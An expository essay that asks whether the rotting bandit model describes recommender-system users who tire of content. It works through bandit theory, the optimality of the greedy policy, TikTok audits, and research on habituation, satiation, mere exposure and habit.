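# Rotting bandits as a model of users who tire of recommended content

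## Recommenders, bandits and the question of tired users

A rotting bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice in which an option's reward shrinks the more often it is chosen. The name comes from *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017), and one of the paper's examples is an advertisement that works less well on a person with each showing. The model also seems to suit the feeds of YouTube, TikTok or a music service, which keep offering people the kind of thing they responded to before, and people may tire of it. Judging how well it suits them takes some background on recommender systems and on bandits, the older family of models that includes rotting bandits.

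### How a recommender chooses

A recommender system chooses a few items to show each user from a stock too large for anyone to look through. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe the usual design in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. A predictive model gives each item a score, $s(u,i,c)$, which estimates the value of showing item $i$ to user $u$ in context $c$. The context can include the time of day, the device and what the user just did. The system then sorts the items by score and shows the top of the list.

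Most users never rate anything, so platforms base the scores on implicit feedback, which is behaviour not intended as an opinion, such as purchases, searches and time spent on an item. In practice, the "value" in the formula is often the probability of a click or some other measurable response. Such responses are called engagement, and according to De Pasquale and colleagues, most recommenders mainly optimise for it.

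Platforms count different user responses. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the ranking code that X published in January 2026 predicts the probability of fifteen reactions to a post, including replies, reposts, mutes and blocks, then weights and combines these probabilities. YouTube says its main signals include watch history, searches, likes, dislikes, "Not interested" clicks, and surveys in which viewers rate videos they have watched.

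Whatever signals the system uses, it logs how users react to what it shows them, then trains on that log to produce the next round of scores. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reduces this loop to steps that a computer can simulate: score the items, recommend the highest-scoring few, let users choose from the list or on their own, retrain, and repeat. An item that gets a response rises in the ranking, so it is shown more often and has more chances to get another. If a user never sees an item, the log contains no response to it, and nobody can tell from the log whether the user would have disliked the item or just never saw it.

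Auditors can study the loop from outside TikTok by setting up automated accounts with scripted tastes and recording what the feed serves them. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that watching a video for longer did more to personalise the feed than liking it or following its creator. For accounts that lingered on a fixed list of subjects, the share of matching videos rose steadily. The comparison with likes and follows is shaky, because those actions were missing from the data TikTok supplied for most of the accounts. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, had each account watch every video on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) among the 200 it was shown. They then copied the accounts, including their viewing history, and tested ways of rejecting the topic. Skipping videos on the topic led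 to fewer of them in the feed, and pressing "Not Interested" usually reduced the number further. When copies went back to watching these videos, the topic came to dominate many of the feeds again.

Recommenders tend to serve more of the same, but not always. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran an audit with 68 accounts. The feed leaned heavily towards cooking for accounts that liked cooking, but for vaccines and climate change it tended to replace polarising videos with neutral ones. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) used real users' histories to estimate that TikTok was acting on their known interests in 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos. That leaves much room for other material, so users could tire of a topic more slowly.

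Scripted accounts also cannot get bored, which is their most important limitation for this subject. A script watches the last cooking video exactly as it watched the first. Audits that use these accounts can therefore show how the recommender responds to a user's behavior, but not how the user's interest changes in response to the recommendations.

### The feed as a multi-armed bandit

The multi-armed bandit is the standard mathematical model of a system that must choose and learn at the same time. The name refers to a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. A small feed of recommended content can illustrate the same problem.

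Suppose a feed can show one viewer videos about cooking, football or travel. Each topic is an arm, and showing a video on that topic is a pull of the arm. After each pull the system records a reward, here 1 if the viewer watches to the end and 0 if not. Suppose this viewer finishes 60% of cooking videos, 50% of football videos and 30% of travel videos, but the system has no access to these figures. The aim is to collect as many finished videos as possible in 100 showings. The number of showings is called the horizon and is usually written $T$.

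When the system shows a cooking video, it learns something about cooking and nothing about the other two topics. It therefore has to use some showings to learn what the viewer likes and the rest to apply what it has learned. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) calls these exploration and exploitation. A rule that shows one video from each topic and then always shows the topic with the best average so far can explore too little. If the first cooking video flops and at least one of the others succeeds, cooking has an average of zero, the successful topic's average always stays above zero, and the viewer never sees cooking again. With the figures above, this happens in 26% of cases, and the viewer is left with a topic they like less.

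A rule that tests for longer shows each topic ten times and then commits to the apparent winner. Compared with always showing cooking, the test phase has an expected loss of 4 finished videos, 0.1 for each of the ten football showings and 0.3 for each of the ten travel showings. If the system then settles on cooking, it loses nothing more. But after only ten trials of each topic, football will be ahead of cooking by chance in roughly one case in four, and staying with football for the remaining 70 showings loses another 7.

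These losses are what the field calls regret: the total reward of the best possible policy minus the total reward that the algorithm obtained. When rewards are fixed, the best policy is simply to pull the best arm every time, and Slivkins writes regret as

$$R(T)=\mu^{*}\,T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t),$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best arm (0.6 here) and $\mu(a_t)$ is the average reward of the arm that the algorithm pulled in round $t$. The patient rule has a regret of 4 in the lucky case and 11 if it settles on football.

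Theorists care most about how regret grows with the horizon $T$. An algorithm that never learned would lose the same amount on every showing, so its regret would grow in proportion to $T$. Slivkins proves that testing every arm for a well-chosen period and then committing to one keeps expected regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and that rules which adapt their exploration to the results reduce it to about $\sqrt{T}$. At the second rate, a horizon a hundred times longer brings only ten times the regret, so the average loss per showing falls to a tenth. A guarantee of low regret is usually a bound of this kind, and it covers only the reward that the system records, not whether users later regret how they spent their time.

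Few recommenders in service are bandit algorithms in the strict sense. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, observe that most use supervised learning, which predicts a response from past examples, while theorists use bandits to study the decision problem. They also point to bandit and reinforcement-learning methods running on large platforms such as YouTube. De Pasquale and colleagues regard reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise long-run reward, as still largely experimental for recommendation. A bandit is best read as a model of the task rather than of the software. Unlike a pure prediction model, it captures how the choice of what to show now determines what the system can learn later.

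### Why fixed rewards are doubtful for people

The textbook model assumes that an arm's average reward never changes. This is often reasonable in its usual applications, because each round brings a different person. In Slivkins's medical example, a new patient arrives for every treatment decision. In his news example, every visitor is a new person drawn from the same population, so one reader's boredom with a headline has no effect on the next reader.

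A personal feed pulls its arms repeatedly on the same person. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021) give everyday examples of satiation, such as hearing a song for the fifth time in a row or eating pizza for dinner after pizza for lunch. The 2023 field test examined the fixed-reward assumption with people reading comics and found that, within half an hour, their ratings depended on the order of the comics.

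Suppose that in the three-topic feed, each cooking video makes the viewer one percentage point less likely to finish the next one. By the eleventh, the viewer is no more likely to finish a cooking video than a football video, and after 60 showings the chance has fallen to zero. A feed that showed only cooking for all 100 showings would end with about 18 finished videos, instead of the 60 that the fixed-reward model predicts. The loop described earlier makes this a practical problem, because a topic's early success leads the feed to repeat it.

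Levine and colleagues model this sort of decline by assuming that an arm's expected reward either falls or stays the same as the number of pulls increases. The same arm may not be the best choice throughout, so regret has to compare the algorithm with the best sequence of choices. But a song may become enjoyable again after a week's rest, as the 2021 paper on rebounding bandits assumes, and people come to like some things more with repetition.

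The choice of what an arm represents also matters. A viewer can be tired of one video but still happy to see others on its topic, or tired of a creator but not of the subject. Viewers also don't always notice what they are shown. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said in an interview summarised by PPC Land (2026) that viewers complain in surveys of seeing the same recommendation too often. The company has experimented with a cap of eight showings per video, but viewers sometimes respond to a later attempt. In one case, the logs recorded 19 recommendations of a creator's recent uploads to a viewer who had not noticed them. A model that slightly lowers the arm's value at every pull would count all 19.

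### Three meanings of "preference"

Saying that users have tired of something they used to prefer can mean that any of three quantities has changed, and researchers call all three "preference".

Engagement is what users do, such as clicking, continuing to watch or coming back, and platforms have plenty of data on it. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues remark that systems train on clicks, ratings and purchases because preferences are "seldom directly observed".

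Momentary enjoyment is how good the experience is while it lasts. The comics study came close to measuring it by asking readers to score each comic from 1 to 9 right after reading it, and YouTube tries to measure something similar with its surveys. Enjoyment can easily differ from engagement. Beaupré gives the example of a viewer who watches a video to the end, waiting for a payoff that never arrives, which produces a high watch time even though the viewer didn't enjoy the video.

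Considered preference is what the user would endorse on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate it with a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will move it out of reach. Kleinberg and colleagues count the wishes of the long-run, reflective self as the person's actual preferences. They argue that even a company with no thought of profit could, like the well-meaning host, make its users worse off by treating what they do as proof of what they want.

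Someone might watch a sixth cooking video to the end at one in the morning, quite enjoy it, and wish the next day that they had slept instead. The log would record a success, an honest survey answer at the time would show a milder one, and the person's considered judgment would be negative. Conversely, a person may skip the second half of a language lesson, find the first half dull, and still want lessons to keep appearing.

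Boredom can affect a user's viewing, enjoyment and welfare at different times. A user may enjoy the content less but keep watching out of habit, in which case the recorded reward stays level and a system that tracks it detects no problem. Viewing may also drop because the user has learned to bake bread and is content to stop, and then a declining arm is no sign of harm. Any claim about welfare, meaning how good the outcome is for the user, therefore needs a stated standard. That standard could be enjoyment or considered preference, which may conflict.

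This leaves three questions about the rotting model. Does it describe how people tire, given that an arm can lose value but never regain it? Where it does, what does it predict about how a feed would divide its showings among topics and how users would respond? And if an algorithm is proven to keep regret low while its arms decay, does that limit on lost clicks and viewing time also limit what users themselves would consider a loss?

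## The rested rotting arm and what it predicts

The rotting model gives each arm a list of expected rewards, one for each pull. In the earlier example of a viewer tiring of cooking videos, the cooking list begins 60%, 59%, 58%. Each time the feed shows a cooking video, the expected reward is the next value on that list. Showing other videos doesn't change the feed's position on the cooking list.

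### The definition

Write $\mu_i(n)$ for the expected reward of arm $i$ after $n$ pulls of that arm, so that $\mu_i(0)$ is the value of a fresh arm. Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2019), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, require every arm to satisfy

$$0\;\le\;\mu_i(n)-\mu_i(n+1)\;\le\;L .$$

The left-hand inequality is the rotting assumption: a pull never raises an arm's value. The right-hand one limits the damage, since no single pull can lower the value by more than $L$. They also assume that a fresh arm is worth between 0 and $L$. (Levine and colleagues number the values from the first pull, so their $\mu_i(1)$ is $\mu_i(0)$ here.)

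The definition does not specify how an arm's reward declines. The reward may fall a little with every pull, or stay constant for a hundred pulls and then drop sharply. It may also never change, so the textbook bandit with fixed rewards is a special case of the rotting model.

The system records only a noisy version of these values. A viewer with a 58% chance of finishing a video either finishes it or doesn't, and by luck may abandon the first three cooking videos and finish the next two even though the underlying probability is falling. The model therefore predicts averages, and testing its predictions takes many viewers or many pulls.

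Heidari, Kearns and Roth studied the noiseless version in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits* (2016), with crowdsourced workers in mind. Someone who transcribes number plates from photographs can do the job well from the start, but may get worse as it becomes tedious. Levine and colleagues added noise the following year. They credit Mandelbaum with finding an optimal policy for non-increasing rewards in 1987, for the case where the rewards are known in advance and later ones count for less.

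### Rested and restless decay

A joke gets weaker each time a listener hears it. They can still enjoy it fairly well after one hearing, but probably not after ten. A news story about tonight's election loses value by the hour, even for people who have never seen it.

The joke is a rested arm, whose value $\mu_i(n)$ depends on the number of pulls, and the news story is a restless arm, whose value $\mu_i(t)$ depends on the time. In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) give a similar pair of examples from recommendation: a user who hears too many songs of one genre, and content that goes out of date. They also found restless decay, which doesn't require a reader to see an article twice, in ten days of click data from Yahoo's front page in May 2009. The chance of a click on a news article tended to fall between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m.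 US Eastern time, probably because people read less news at night.

If a recommender saves both items for next week, the joke will keep its value, but the election story will be worth much less. The recommender also causes rested decay, because a rested arm loses value only when it is shown.

An analyst may not be able to tell from an ordinary log which kind of decay is occurring. If a viewer sees one episode of a series every day for a month, the number of showings rises with the number of days, so either could explain a fall in viewing. To separate the two effects, the analyst needs data on people who have seen different numbers of episodes by the same date.

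### Why the greedy policy is the best plan

Take two arms with the following values, and a feed with six showings to fill.

A: 10, 7, 4, 1, 1, 1

B: 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3

The greedy policy always pulls the arm whose next value is highest. It takes 10 and 7 from A, then 6 and 5 from B, and then the two 4s in either order. The total is 36. There are 64 possible sequences of six pulls, but only seven ways to divide the pulls between the arms, and each division has one total:

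| Pulls of A | Pulls of B | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 24 |
| 1 | 5 | 31 |
| 2 | 4 | 35 |
| 3 | 3 | 36 |
| 4 | 2 | 33 |
| 5 | 1 | 29 |
| 6 | 0 | 24 |

Three pulls of each arm give a total reward of 36 in any order. For example, pulling B three times first gives rewards of 6, 5 and 4, followed by 10, 7 and 4 from the other arm.

The general proof takes three steps.

1. *Only the number of pulls matters.* The third pull of an arm pays the third value on its list, whenever that pull happens. A plan that pulls arm $i$ a total of $N_i$ times therefore collects the first $N_i$ values on that list, and its total expected reward is
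$$J=\sum_i\;\sum_{n=0}^{N_i-1}\mu_i(n).$$
The order of the pulls does not appear in the formula.

2. *There is a ceiling.* A plan with $T$ pulls collects $T$ separate values from the lists. It can't do better than the $T$ largest values on all the lists combined.

3. *The greedy policy reaches the ceiling.* Because no list ever rises, the next value on a list is at least as large as everything below it. The highest of these next values is therefore the largest value still uncollected anywhere. The greedy policy takes the largest value, then the second largest, and so on until it has the $T$ largest.

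The first step depends on the arms being rested and the third on their rotting. If the values in a list could increase, a higher value might come after a low first one, and the greedy policy might never reach it.

Heidari and colleagues prove the result by induction on the number of pulls. Levine and colleagues start from a rival plan, insert a greedy pull where the plan first departs from the greedy policy, and drop the plan's last pull. As written, that exchange can lower the total. If A is worth 10 and then 1, while B is always worth 5, the exchange turns B, A, B, worth 20, into A, B, A, worth 16. Their conclusion is still correct, and the proof can be repaired by moving the rival plan's own later pull of A forward and dropping the last pull only if the plan has no later pull of A.

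The greedy policy never uses the horizon. The best plan for six showings is also the start of the best plan for six hundred, so a feed doesn't need to know when the viewer will leave. This matters for the common complaint that recommenders sacrifice the long run for the next click. If users tire exactly as the model describes, and the system knows the values, always chasing the next click also produces the most clicks over any period. A feed that loses engagement through short-sightedness must be dealing with users who break one of the model's assumptions. (With restless arms the greedy policy is also optimal, because nothing the system shows affects later values, but it can fail when a feed contains both kinds of arm.)

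The greedy plan is also the benchmark for measuring regret. Heidari and colleagues call the shortfall from the best possible sequence "policy regret" to distinguish it from measures that compare an algorithm with a single arm. In the example, either arm alone yields 24, so a feed that showed only A would match the best single arm but miss a third of the available reward.

### What a greedy feed would look like

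In a longer example, the three-topic feed from the previous section again starts with chances of 60% for cooking, 50% for football and 30% for travel. Every topic, not just cooking, now loses one percentage point each time the feed shows it, and the feed's algorithm is given the starting chances and the rate of loss.

The first ten videos are all about cooking. By then the viewer's chance of finishing a cooking video has fallen to 50%, the same as for football, so the feed mixes the two. Both reach 30% after 50 showings in total, and the feed then adds travel. After 100 showings, the viewer has seen about 47 cooking videos, 37 football videos and 16 travel videos, and has finished about 33 of them. If the feed had shown only cooking, the viewer would have finished about 18.

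The first prediction is that variety appears without planning or a rule about diversity. It appears late, though, since the viewer sees ten cooking videos before anything else and about 50 videos before the first one on travel. If the chance of finishing a cooking video levelled off at 51%, the feed would show cooking forever. That would be the best choice by the feed's own measure, so a monotonous feed is not evidence against the model.

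The second prediction is that the arms in use move towards a common value. By the end of the example, the chance of finishing the next video is 13% or 14% for every topic. In general, the next values of all the arms in use stay within $L$ of one another. When the system last pulled an arm, that arm had the highest value available, and this maximum never rises. The arm's value before that pull was therefore at least the best arm's current value, and the pull lowered it by no more than $L$. An arm that has never appeared starts no higher than the best arm's current value.

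These figures are averages for the next showing, and they can differ greatly from averages over the whole log. In the example, the viewer finished about 37% of the cooking videos and about 22% of the travel videos, even though the two topics now have almost the same value. An analyst would be wrong to recommend more cooking because of its higher past completion rate.

The third prediction is that reward per pull never rises under the greedy policy, since the policy collects values from largest to smallest. Here the chance that the user finishes a video falls from 60% to 14%. Other policies can produce a rise, as when the earlier feed exhausted B before trying A. Real recommenders have to learn the values, so a rising completion rate may only mean that the system has found something better. It is fairer to test each arm separately, because an arm's expected reward never rises from one pull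 to the next under any policy.

### Order, breaks and other arms

Three further predictions concern the user alone and should hold whatever policy the feed follows.

One prediction is that order and spacing do not affect the total reward. Ten cooking videos in one evening produce the same total, and leave the viewer just as tired of cooking, as one a week for ten weeks. An individual rating may still depend on what came before, so the order effects in the comics experiment count against fixed rewards but not necessarily against rotting. A difference in total enjoyment between two groups who read the same comics in different orders would be evidence against rotting.

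The model also predicts that taking a break from a type of content does not make a user less tired of it. A viewer who gives up cooking videos for a year returns exactly as tired of them as before. This is probably the hardest of the predictions to believe, and theorists have built separate models in which value recovers during a break.

Finally, tiring of one arm leaves the others untouched. Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *Linear Bandits with Memory*, object that listening to rock should reduce interest in rock and, to a smaller extent, in pop, because the genres are related. A pop-rock song should wear out the taste for rock less than a pure rock song does. In their model, each song is a vector of features, and recent plays lower the value of songs with similar features. If the songs have no features in common and the memory of past plays is unlimited, a song's value after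 $n$ plays can take the form

$$\mu_i(n)=\frac{(1+n)^{\gamma}}{\sqrt{K}},\qquad \gamma\le 0,$$

where $K$ is the number of songs. That is a rested rotting arm, so the original model covers the case in which songs are entirely unlike one another.

The greedy policy can perform poorly when showing one arm also tires the user of others. Suppose a feed has six showings and three kinds of video: cooking, travel, and food tours that combine the two. A food tour makes the viewer more tired of all three kinds. A cooking video makes the viewer more tired of cooking and food tours but not travel, and a travel video makes the viewer more tired of travel and food tours but not cooking. A food tour is worth 3 and the others are worth 2, but each kind becomes worthless after three showings of videos that make the viewer more tired of it. The greedy policy shows three food tours and earns 9, after which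 all three kinds are worthless. Three cooking videos followed by three travel videos would have earned 12.

The example adapts a construction from *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (Genalti, Mussi and colleagues, 2024). That paper shows that when such overlaps can take any form, finding the best plan is NP-hard even for someone who knows every value, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Clerici and colleagues prove that in their model the greedy policy's regret can grow in proportion to the horizon. *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (Ann, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends that result to responses such as clicks and bounded ratings.

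A finding that order doesn't matter would not show that tiredness stays within one arm, because order can be irrelevant even when arms affect one another. *Influential Bandits* (Sato and Ito, 2025) describes a model in which each pull raises or lowers the value of every arm by a fixed amount, and arm A affects arm B as much as B affects A. If a comedy makes the next horror film more enjoyable, a horror film makes the next comedy more enjoyable by the same amount, so swapping them leaves the total unchanged.

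Sato and Ito also looked for spillover in MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They fitted their model separately to 73 users with at least 4,096 ratings each. On average, the estimates showed that people tired of horror and of comedy as they watched more of each, while watching comedies made horror films more enjoyable. Tiredness also seemed to spread among action, adventure and fantasy films.

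The evidence is weak because the model predicted users' final ratings only slightly better than fixed averages did, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its mathematical form also meant that repeating a genre could never increase enjoyment. When Sato and Ito removed that restriction, predictions improved a little more, and some estimates showed reinforcement, meaning that watching similar films raised ratings. The rested rotting model also excludes reinforcement, so for some users it may be wrong about both spillover and whether enjoyment rises or falls.

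### What counts as an arm

Each prediction says something different depending on whether the arms are videos or topics:

| Prediction | If an arm is one video | If an arm is a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Variety appears without planning | The feed stops repeating a video but may show a hundred others like it | The feed moves on to other subjects |
| Arms in use approach a common value | Another showing of one familiar video is worth about as much as another showing of the next | Another cooking video is worth about as much as another football video |
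| Reward per pull never rises under the greedy policy | True only if no better videos join the catalogue | True even when new cooking videos arrive |
| Order and spacing do not matter | Watching a video twice tonight is worth as much as watching it tonight and next year | A week of cooking and then a week of football is worth as much as alternating them |
| A break restores nothing | An old favourite stays as stale as it was | A month without cooking does not revive interest in it |
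| Other arms are untouched | Ten pasta videos leave the eleventh completely fresh | Too much cooking does not affect interest in restaurant reviews |

Creators fall in between. If a viewer tires of one chef, a feed that tracks creators may show another chef's pasta recipes, but a feed that tracks topics would show less cooking altogether.

When each arm is a single video, the size of the catalogue matters a great deal. Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2022), in *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits*, study an endless supply of items with starting values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so there is always a fresh item worth almost 1, however many the user has tired of. A recommender that knew every value could keep reward per pull near the maximum forever and avoid the decline seen in the three-topic feed. In practice the system doesn't know which fresh items are good, so it has to keep searching for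 them as the old ones wear out.

There may also be no repetition to study at this level. Sato and Ito treated genres as arms partly because each MovieLens user picks a given film at most once. If nobody sees an item twice, the rotting model makes the same predictions as a fixed-reward model.

Grouping items into topics is exactly right in one case, when arms fall into closed groups and showing any member advances the decline of every member and of nothing outside the group. Genalti and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is still optimal in this case. Each group behaves like a single rotting arm whose value at each stage is that of its best member at that stage.

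Even then, order can matter within a group. Suppose a breaking-news clip about football is worth 10 to a fresh viewer and 2 to one who has just seen any football video, while a highlights reel is worth 5 either way. The clip followed by the reel gives 15, and the reel followed by the clip gives 7. A log that recorded both sequences only as "football, football" would show two different totals for the same entry.

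Real topics are unlikely to be closed in this sense, since a food tour belongs to both cooking and travel. The choice of arm is therefore an empirical claim about how tiredness spreads, and researchers need to make it before testing the model. Suppose a viewer abandons ten pasta videos in a row, takes a week off and then enjoys an eleventh. If cooking is the arm, its value seems to have recovered, which cannot happen in the model. If each video is an arm, the eleventh was fresh and nothing has recovered. But then the first ten were fresh too, and the model doesn't explain why the viewer abandoned all ten.

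## Habituation, satiation and lasting loss of preference

Someone may abandon ten pasta videos, take a week off and enjoy the eleventh. Researchers have studied weakening responses to repetition since the early twentieth century, and they distinguish several processes that could look alike in a platform's log. Some wear off during a break, some last, and others make people respond more strongly to repetition, at least for a while.

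### Habituation

In habituation, a response to a repeated stimulus weakens for reasons other than tired muscles or dulled senses. For example, a person jumps at the first bang from a building site and hardly notices the twentieth. The standard description is a list of nine characteristics that goes back to Thompson and Spencer in 1966. Specialists met in 2007 to review the list, and Rankin and colleagues, in *Habituation revisited* (2009), made few changes beyond adding a tenth characteristic for long-lasting habituation. According to *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, researchers agree far more on the list than on the theory behind it.

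The rotting model fits the first item on the list, that the response falls with repetition until it levels off. It conflicts with the second, spontaneous recovery, in which the response returns at least partly after the stimulus stops.

Presenting a stimulus more frequently makes the response fall faster or further, and also recover sooner. Someone who watches ten cooking videos in one evening should therefore tire of them more than someone who watches one a week for ten weeks, but should also recover more quickly. The rotting model predicts no difference between the two viewers.

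Two less familiar characteristics of habituation could matter for a feed. First, repetition can continue to have an effect after the response has levelled off, for instance by delaying recovery. A viewer who already skips every cooking video would behave the same after ten more, but might take longer to regain interest in the subject. In the rotting model, further pulls of an arm at its floor have no effect on its reward. Second, after several rounds of decline and recovery, the response tends to fall faster each time, so a viewer could return from a break as keen as ever but tire sooner than before.

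Habituation also generalises to similar stimuli, while a sufficiently different stimulus still gets a fresh response. The basic rotting model leaves out this kind of spillover, such as from rock to pop or from horror to comedy. The model also has no way to represent dishabituation, in which a different stimulus revives the response to the original one. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment in which watching television during a meal had this effect, and people ate more. On a feed, a startling news clip might make the next cooking video interesting again.

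Most of this research concerns reflexes, in which a stimulus provokes the response. Choosing to watch another video is more like working for a reward. Lloyd and colleagues argue that rewards habituate in the same way, citing experiments in which animals could switch on a light. The animals responded less and less within a session, even though light does not cause satiation. More frequent rewards could also go with less responding. Lloyd and colleagues propose that rewards that meet no bodily need lose their effect quickly, while food loses its effect slowly. Short videos would then lose their effect quickly too, though findings from laboratory animals may not apply to people using phones.

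Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that habituation is sometimes specific to the context in which it occurred. A viewer who has tired of watching cooking videos on the bus may still enjoy them at home.

### Satiation

Habituation can affect any response, but satiation concerns enjoyment. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, defines satiation, which psychologists also call hedonic decline, as the drop in enjoyment with repeated consumption. He thinks that nearly everyone satiates on nearly everything, given enough of it. Galak and Redden (2018), in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, divide the causes of satiation into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflections on their own consumption.

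Feedback from the body explains less of satiation than most people assume, even for food. Redden points out that liking for a food can fall within a couple of minutes of eating it, too soon for digestion to be the cause, and that people who are "full" still salivate over dessert. Satiation seems to come partly from reflecting on how much one has already consumed. In one experiment, people looked at the same beach photograph for five minutes and then reported how often they had seen it. Some were given a scale altered to make their answers come out high, and they enjoyed the photograph less the next time.

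Labels also affect how quickly people tire of something. When people ate the same assortment of jellybeans, those who saw labels such as "cherry" and "lemon" tired of them less quickly than those who saw only "jellybean". Whether something feels repetitive therefore depends partly on how the person categorizes it, and a feed's "cooking" category may be broader or narrower than the viewer's.

The rotting model assumes that spacing makes no difference, and *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) comes close to testing this directly. People chose favourites from 21 songs, and some of them then heard their top choice nine times, rating it after each play on a 101-point scale. Enjoyment fell by about 3 points per play when the plays were back to back, and by about 0.6 when they were a minute apart, a decline too small to distinguish from zero. (The paper calls these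 slopes standardised, but a standardised slope of −3 is impossible with a single predictor, so they are presumably points on the scale.) Only 20 people heard the song back to back, but the difference between the two rates of decline was statistically significant.

Recovery can take much longer than a minute. Redden describes a study in which people ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks and did not tire of it, so a week was apparently enough. But in *Variety Amnesia* (Galak, Redden and Kruger, 2009), people who listened to a favourite song 20 times seemed to have recovered very little three weeks later. Those who first recalled other songs they had heard in the meantime regained significantly more of their enjoyment, according to Scientific American's *Mixing memory with reality can bring pleasure to the routine*. This suggests that the remaining tiredness depends on more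 than the number of past plays.

*Lack of Autonomy and Spontaneous Recovery from Hedonic Decline* (Si, Hu and Dai, 2025) reports four laboratory studies in which people's enjoyment recovered more slowly when their choices were constrained. If this extends to recommenders, people could stay tired of a topic for longer after watching it on an autoplaying feed than after searching for it themselves.

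People tire in different ways. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily or drops early. The rotting model can represent all three patterns, but averaging across the groups may produce a smooth decline that describes none of them.

### Sensitisation, mere exposure and habit

Repetition can also strengthen a response. In Groves and Thompson's 1970s theory, habituation competes with an opposing process, sensitisation. *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* explains that sensitisation, when present, dominates early and produces a temporary rise in response before habituation takes over. The first clip in a run of horror videos might put a viewer on edge, so the second has more effect.

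People can also come to like something more simply because they have met it before, which is called the mere exposure effect. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004), in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, played 40 students short orchestral excerpts 2, 8 or 32 times. Half the students had to identify the lead instrument, which made them listen closely. Their liking rose up to eight hearings and then fell, and after 32 they liked the excerpts no more than ones they had never heard. The other half heard the music quietly in one ear while they followed a story in the other, and their liking was still rising at 32 hearings.

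A common explanation is that growing familiarity makes the music more pleasant until boredom outweighs it. It is less clear whether music usually follows this rise and fall. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) reports the pattern in streaming logs of new songs and describes two reviews of earlier work. One analysed 268 curves and found a rise and fall overall, but not for sounds. The other classed 50 of 57 music studies as compatible with the full curve or with one side of it, a lenient standard because a steady rise or fall would pass.

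An early rise in liking violates the rotting assumption that an item's reward never increases with repeated plays, so a greedy feed might drop a song after one hearing even if it needs eight. The experiment also casts doubt on modelling reward as a function of the number of pulls. After 32 plays, one group's liking was back at its starting level and the other group liked the music more than at the start, depending on how closely they listened.

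Habit changes behaviour without necessarily changing enjoyment. According to Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), most modern accounts hold that context cues a habitual response directly. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tested this by giving 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old, then showing them film trailers for 15 minutes. People liked the stale popcorn less, whether or not they usually ate popcorn at the cinema. Those with weak habits ate much less of it than of the fresh popcorn. Those with strong habits ate nearly as much stale popcorn as fresh, with an estimated gap of about 10% of the box, which was small enough for chance to explain.

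Another 60 people ate the popcorn in a meeting room while watching music videos, and even those with a strong cinema habit ate clearly less stale popcorn than fresh. In a second experiment, at a cinema, eating with the other hand also broke the habit. The statistical evidence for the contrast between cinema and meeting room is modest, and staleness is not the same as boredom. But Neal and colleagues also cite experiments that are a closer parallel, in which animals with long training kept pressing a lever for food after they had eaten their fill.

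Research on addiction distinguishes wanting something from liking it. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, wanting grows as an addiction develops, while liking may fall or stay the same. Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, found that wanting predicted how often people checked social media and liking did not. A later study, *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, found that liking was also related to use, but that wanting explained more of the variation in checking. Both social media studies report correlations between people, so they do not show that anyone's enjoyment fell while their use grew.

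### Temporary dips and lasting losses

It helps to split a person's current enjoyment of a topic into two parts,

$$\text{enjoyment}=b-s,$$

where $b$ is their settled liking for the topic and $s$ is how tired of it they are at the moment. In a temporary dip, $s$ rises and then fades during a break. In a lasting loss of preference, $b$ itself falls.

Suppose two viewers give identical ratings to cooking videos as they watch ten in a row, starting at 60 out of 100 and ending at 50. Both then watch no cooking videos for a month, after which one viewer's rating is back at 60 and the other's is still 50. The rotting model describes only the viewer who stays at 50. The rebounding model of Liu and colleagues describes only the viewer who returns to 60, because in that model $b$ is fixed and tiredness always fades.

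Taken literally, rested rotting covers only lasting losses of interest that the showings themselves cause. A viewer who has learned to bake bread from the videos and needs no more of them fits this better than one who becomes a vegetarian and loses interest in steak recipes that the feed has not shown for months. The vegetarian's loss lasts, but the arm is not rested, because its reward fell without its being shown. Acquired tastes also last, but they are not rotting because interest rises.

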